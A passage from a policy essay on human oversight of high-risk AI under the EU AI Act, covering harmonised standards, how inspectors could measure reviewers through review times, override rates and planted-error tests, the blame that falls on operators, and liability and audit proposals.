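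Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. If the oversight standard required only a training manual and a stop button, a provider with both could claim this presumption even if nobody ever caught an error.

The final standard may also leave much of the problem unsolved. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems and is not specific to any sector. The legal presumption covers the provider's requirements, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The standard might therefore cover how the maker of a scoring tool should design the screen, but not how many files a bank should give each clerk.

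If the standard is late or does not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write common specifications with the same legal effect. It must also issue non-binding guidelines on Articles 14 and 26.

In late November, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because a technical committee may end up deciding how much protection people get. Buying a copy of the German edition of the oversight draft currently costs at least €105.20.

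### Missing authorities and exempt models

The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Delays in setting them up were one reason for the postponement in the Digital Omnibus. A state can also designate an authority without giving it enough staff. Testing a mortgage system requires people who understand lending, statistics and how reviewers work, and banks also want to hire them. The Commission must report on the authorities' resources by August 2028, eight months after they start supervising Annex III systems.

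If a country has no working authority, its residents have nobody to complain to under the Act. Authorities elsewhere can act against the same system, but only if someone supplies or uses it in their territory.

The exemption for models already on the market could matter for longer. It covers deployers as well as providers, so the bank in the example would have no duties under Article 26 if it had bought such a model. The woman could still rely on the GDPR, but the financial supervisor could not fine the bank under the AI Act for leaving the clerk too little time.

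Because a significant design change ends the exemption, an inspector may have to establish which version a provider sold three years earlier and what has changed since. Replacing the model would probably count as significant and a new screen colour presumably would not, but retraining the same model on recent data is harder to classify.

The exemption may also discourage improvements. Suppose a provider wants to rebuild the clerk's screen so that it shows the whole file and flags doubtful scores. If that counts as a significant change, the provider has to meet every requirement for high-risk systems. It could avoid this by leaving the screen as it is. The legislators reasonably wanted to spare companies from having to certify old products again, but an end date for private users, like the one for public authorities, would have limited the damage.

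### What an inspector could measure

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether a company has assigned and trained an overseer, and that this is a poor guide to the overseer's ability. It also argues, much as Bainbridge did, that this ability declines when the system works well. If so, a certificate issued in the first year is weak evidence of the overseer's ability in the fourth.

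AESIA suggests keeping documents that include a manual for the forced-error mode, an explanation of how much autonomy the system has, and a procedure for supervising it. A company could have all of these even if its clerks never noticed an error. But the paper is too pessimistic about regulators, because an authority that can order a test can measure the clerks' ability directly.

Time is the easiest thing to measure. Logs can show when a clerk opened and closed each file, and staffing records help to check the logs. A clerk who handles 300 files in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each, without breaks. If a file contains 20 pages of bank statements, the clerk cannot be reading it. A longer time is weaker evidence that the clerk did read the file, since the clerk may have left it open over lunch.

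The override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes, is also easy to calculate. But a low rate can have causes other than careless review, as with the clerk who approved 99 of 100 mortgage decisions.

The most direct way to check whether a reviewer catches errors is to plant some, as in AESIA's forced-error tests. The test should also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

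### Two banks with the same override rate

Suppose people at each of two banks review 10,000 automated loan decisions a year and override 100 of them, or 1%.

The first bank's system is excellent and makes 100 errors. Its reviewers find 95 of them and overturn five correct decisions. The second bank's system makes 800 errors. Its reviewers barely look at the files and overturn 100 decisions more or less at random to appear busy. Since 8% of the system's decisions are wrong, the reviewers correct about eight errors and overturn about 92 correct decisions.

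| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| System's errors | 100 | 800 |
| Errors corrected | 95 | 8 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 5 | 92 |
| Errors after review | 10 | 884 |
| Expected catches among 100 planted errors | 95 | 1 |

An inspector who looked only at the override rate would treat the banks alike, even though the second leaves its customers with almost 90 times as many errors. The results on the planted errors show the difference immediately.

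Planted errors can also help estimate how many errors the system makes. Suppose independent experts re-examine the first bank's 100 overrides and find 95 justified. If its reviewers catch 95% of planted errors, the estimated total is about 100 errors. At the second bank, eight justified overrides and a catch rate of 1% give an estimate of about 800, but this is very rough because the catch rate is based on a single caught error. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

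A test with 20 planted errors would be enough to expose the second bank, because its reviewers would almost certainly catch none or one. Telling apart reviewers with similar detection rates takes more cases. A reviewer who catches 19 out of 20 errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 76% to 99%, whereas catching 95 out of 100 narrows the range to about 89% to 98%.

Companies could game all three measures. To lengthen review times, a bank could disable the "approve" button for two minutes while the clerk does something else. This would work less well if the inspector compared the total number of cases with the hours staff worked. To raise the override rate, a manager could set a quota, and clerks would meet it by changing loans by a few euros or reversing decisions that nobody is likely to dispute. The inspector should therefore count refusals and approvals separately and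 read a sample of the changes.

Planted errors are harder to game, but a company that chose its own could pick obvious ones, such as an applicant with a negative age. It could also warn staff about the test or assign its best reviewers to it. An inspector can reduce these problems by using real past mistakes, choosing the reviewers at random and arriving unannounced.

AESIA would keep planted errors in a test environment, but people may try harder if they know they are in one. Airport security gets around this with X-ray machines that can project images of fictitious weapons onto real luggage during ordinary work. A message afterwards reveals that the image was false. A bank could do something similar if its system held back every planted decision until the reviewer had learned that it was planted. The risk of confusing planted and real outputs would be harder to justify for an insulin pump.

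### Who gets the blame

A record of who approved what helps an inspector, but it also gives a company someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

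One example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

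Operators can still be at fault even if Elish is right. The driver had a simple duty and neglected it. But an employer who asks one person to watch a machine for hours can predict that attention will sometimes fail, and can change the arrangement.

The AI Act partly avoids the problem because its fines apply to providers and deployers, not their employees. But it does not stop a bank from dismissing the clerk who signed 300 letters a day. Guidance can also shift responsibility to more junior staff. AESIA's comments on automation bias place final responsibility with the people who interact with the system, although elsewhere AESIA assigns responsibility more broadly to people at the provider and the deployer.

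Nominal oversight can also protect companies. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in its title to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safer than it is. The paper points to the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI but excluded some systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved without explaining what the human did.

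The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has not announced a replacement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Without it, people who sue over a careless decision depend mostly on national law and may have to prove what happened inside a system they cannot inspect.

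The new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive also provides for disclosure of evidence and for presumptions when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

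If a defective AI system proposes a dangerous dose of insulin, a tired doctor approves it, and the patient is injured, the manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by pointing to the doctor's mistake. It may still try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. This rule addresses Elish's concern well, at least for physical injuries.

The directive does not help the woman who was refused a mortgage, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination as such. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and certain damage to property and data. She would have to use the GDPR, equality law or the ordinary national rules on fault. Most Annex III uses, from recruitment to benefits, mainly cause harm that the directive does not cover.

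### Proposals for repair

One proposal is to require independent audits. If self-assessment proves ineffective, the Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without new legislation. Providers would object to the fees and the wait, and the Commission must consider whether there are enough notified bodies. An auditor who examined only the design would learn little about the workload of the clerk overseeing the system. A certificate for an Annex III system can also last four years. Audits would be more useful if they included unannounced visits to a few customers.

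Another approach is to require evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. Green would have public agencies justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. Wilson and colleagues similarly urge readers to ask what effect the human has and whether any research demonstrates that effect.

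Such proof costs money, though not always much. If ten reviewers each judged 200 test cases at five minutes a case, they would spend about 167 hours in total, or 21 working days for one person. A bank can afford that, but a company that hires three people a year cannot reasonably test its recruiter on 200 CVs. The provider could run one trial for all its customers, though the result would not apply to a customer with overworked staff. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save much more later. That is plausible for a bank that would otherwise make 884 bad decisions a year, but less so where the people harmed bear the cost rather than the company.

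A company can also check its overseers continuously, for example by having a separate team re-examine a random sample of their decisions. Checking 500 of the 10,000 loan decisions, at 15 minutes each, would take 125 hours a year. The team would expect to find about 44 errors at the second bank and at most one or two at the first. The usual objection is that the second team needs checking too, and that its members may hesitate to criticise colleagues. They would hesitate less if they reported to someone outside the lending department. Small firms may have nobody to spare, so a trade association or the supervisor could check the sample for them.

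*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* suggests a contractual remedy in which the provider promises to pay if its human safeguard fails. A provider with weak oversight would find the promise expensive, so making it would be a sign of quality. If failures are hard to prove, the payment has to exceed the loss. For example, if a client could prove only half of them, a €100,000 loss would require a €200,000 payment. Small providers may not have the money, some insurers began to exclude generative AI from their cover in January 2026, and courts may refuse to enforce a payment they regard as a penalty. The people affected by a decision are also usually not parties to the contract.

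For most companies, a regular sample with some planted errors seems the best value. It costs far less than a full outside audit of every system, and it would show whether overseers still notice mistakes after the system has worked well for years. The supervisor would only need to repeat a small part of the test to check whether the company reported its figures honestly.
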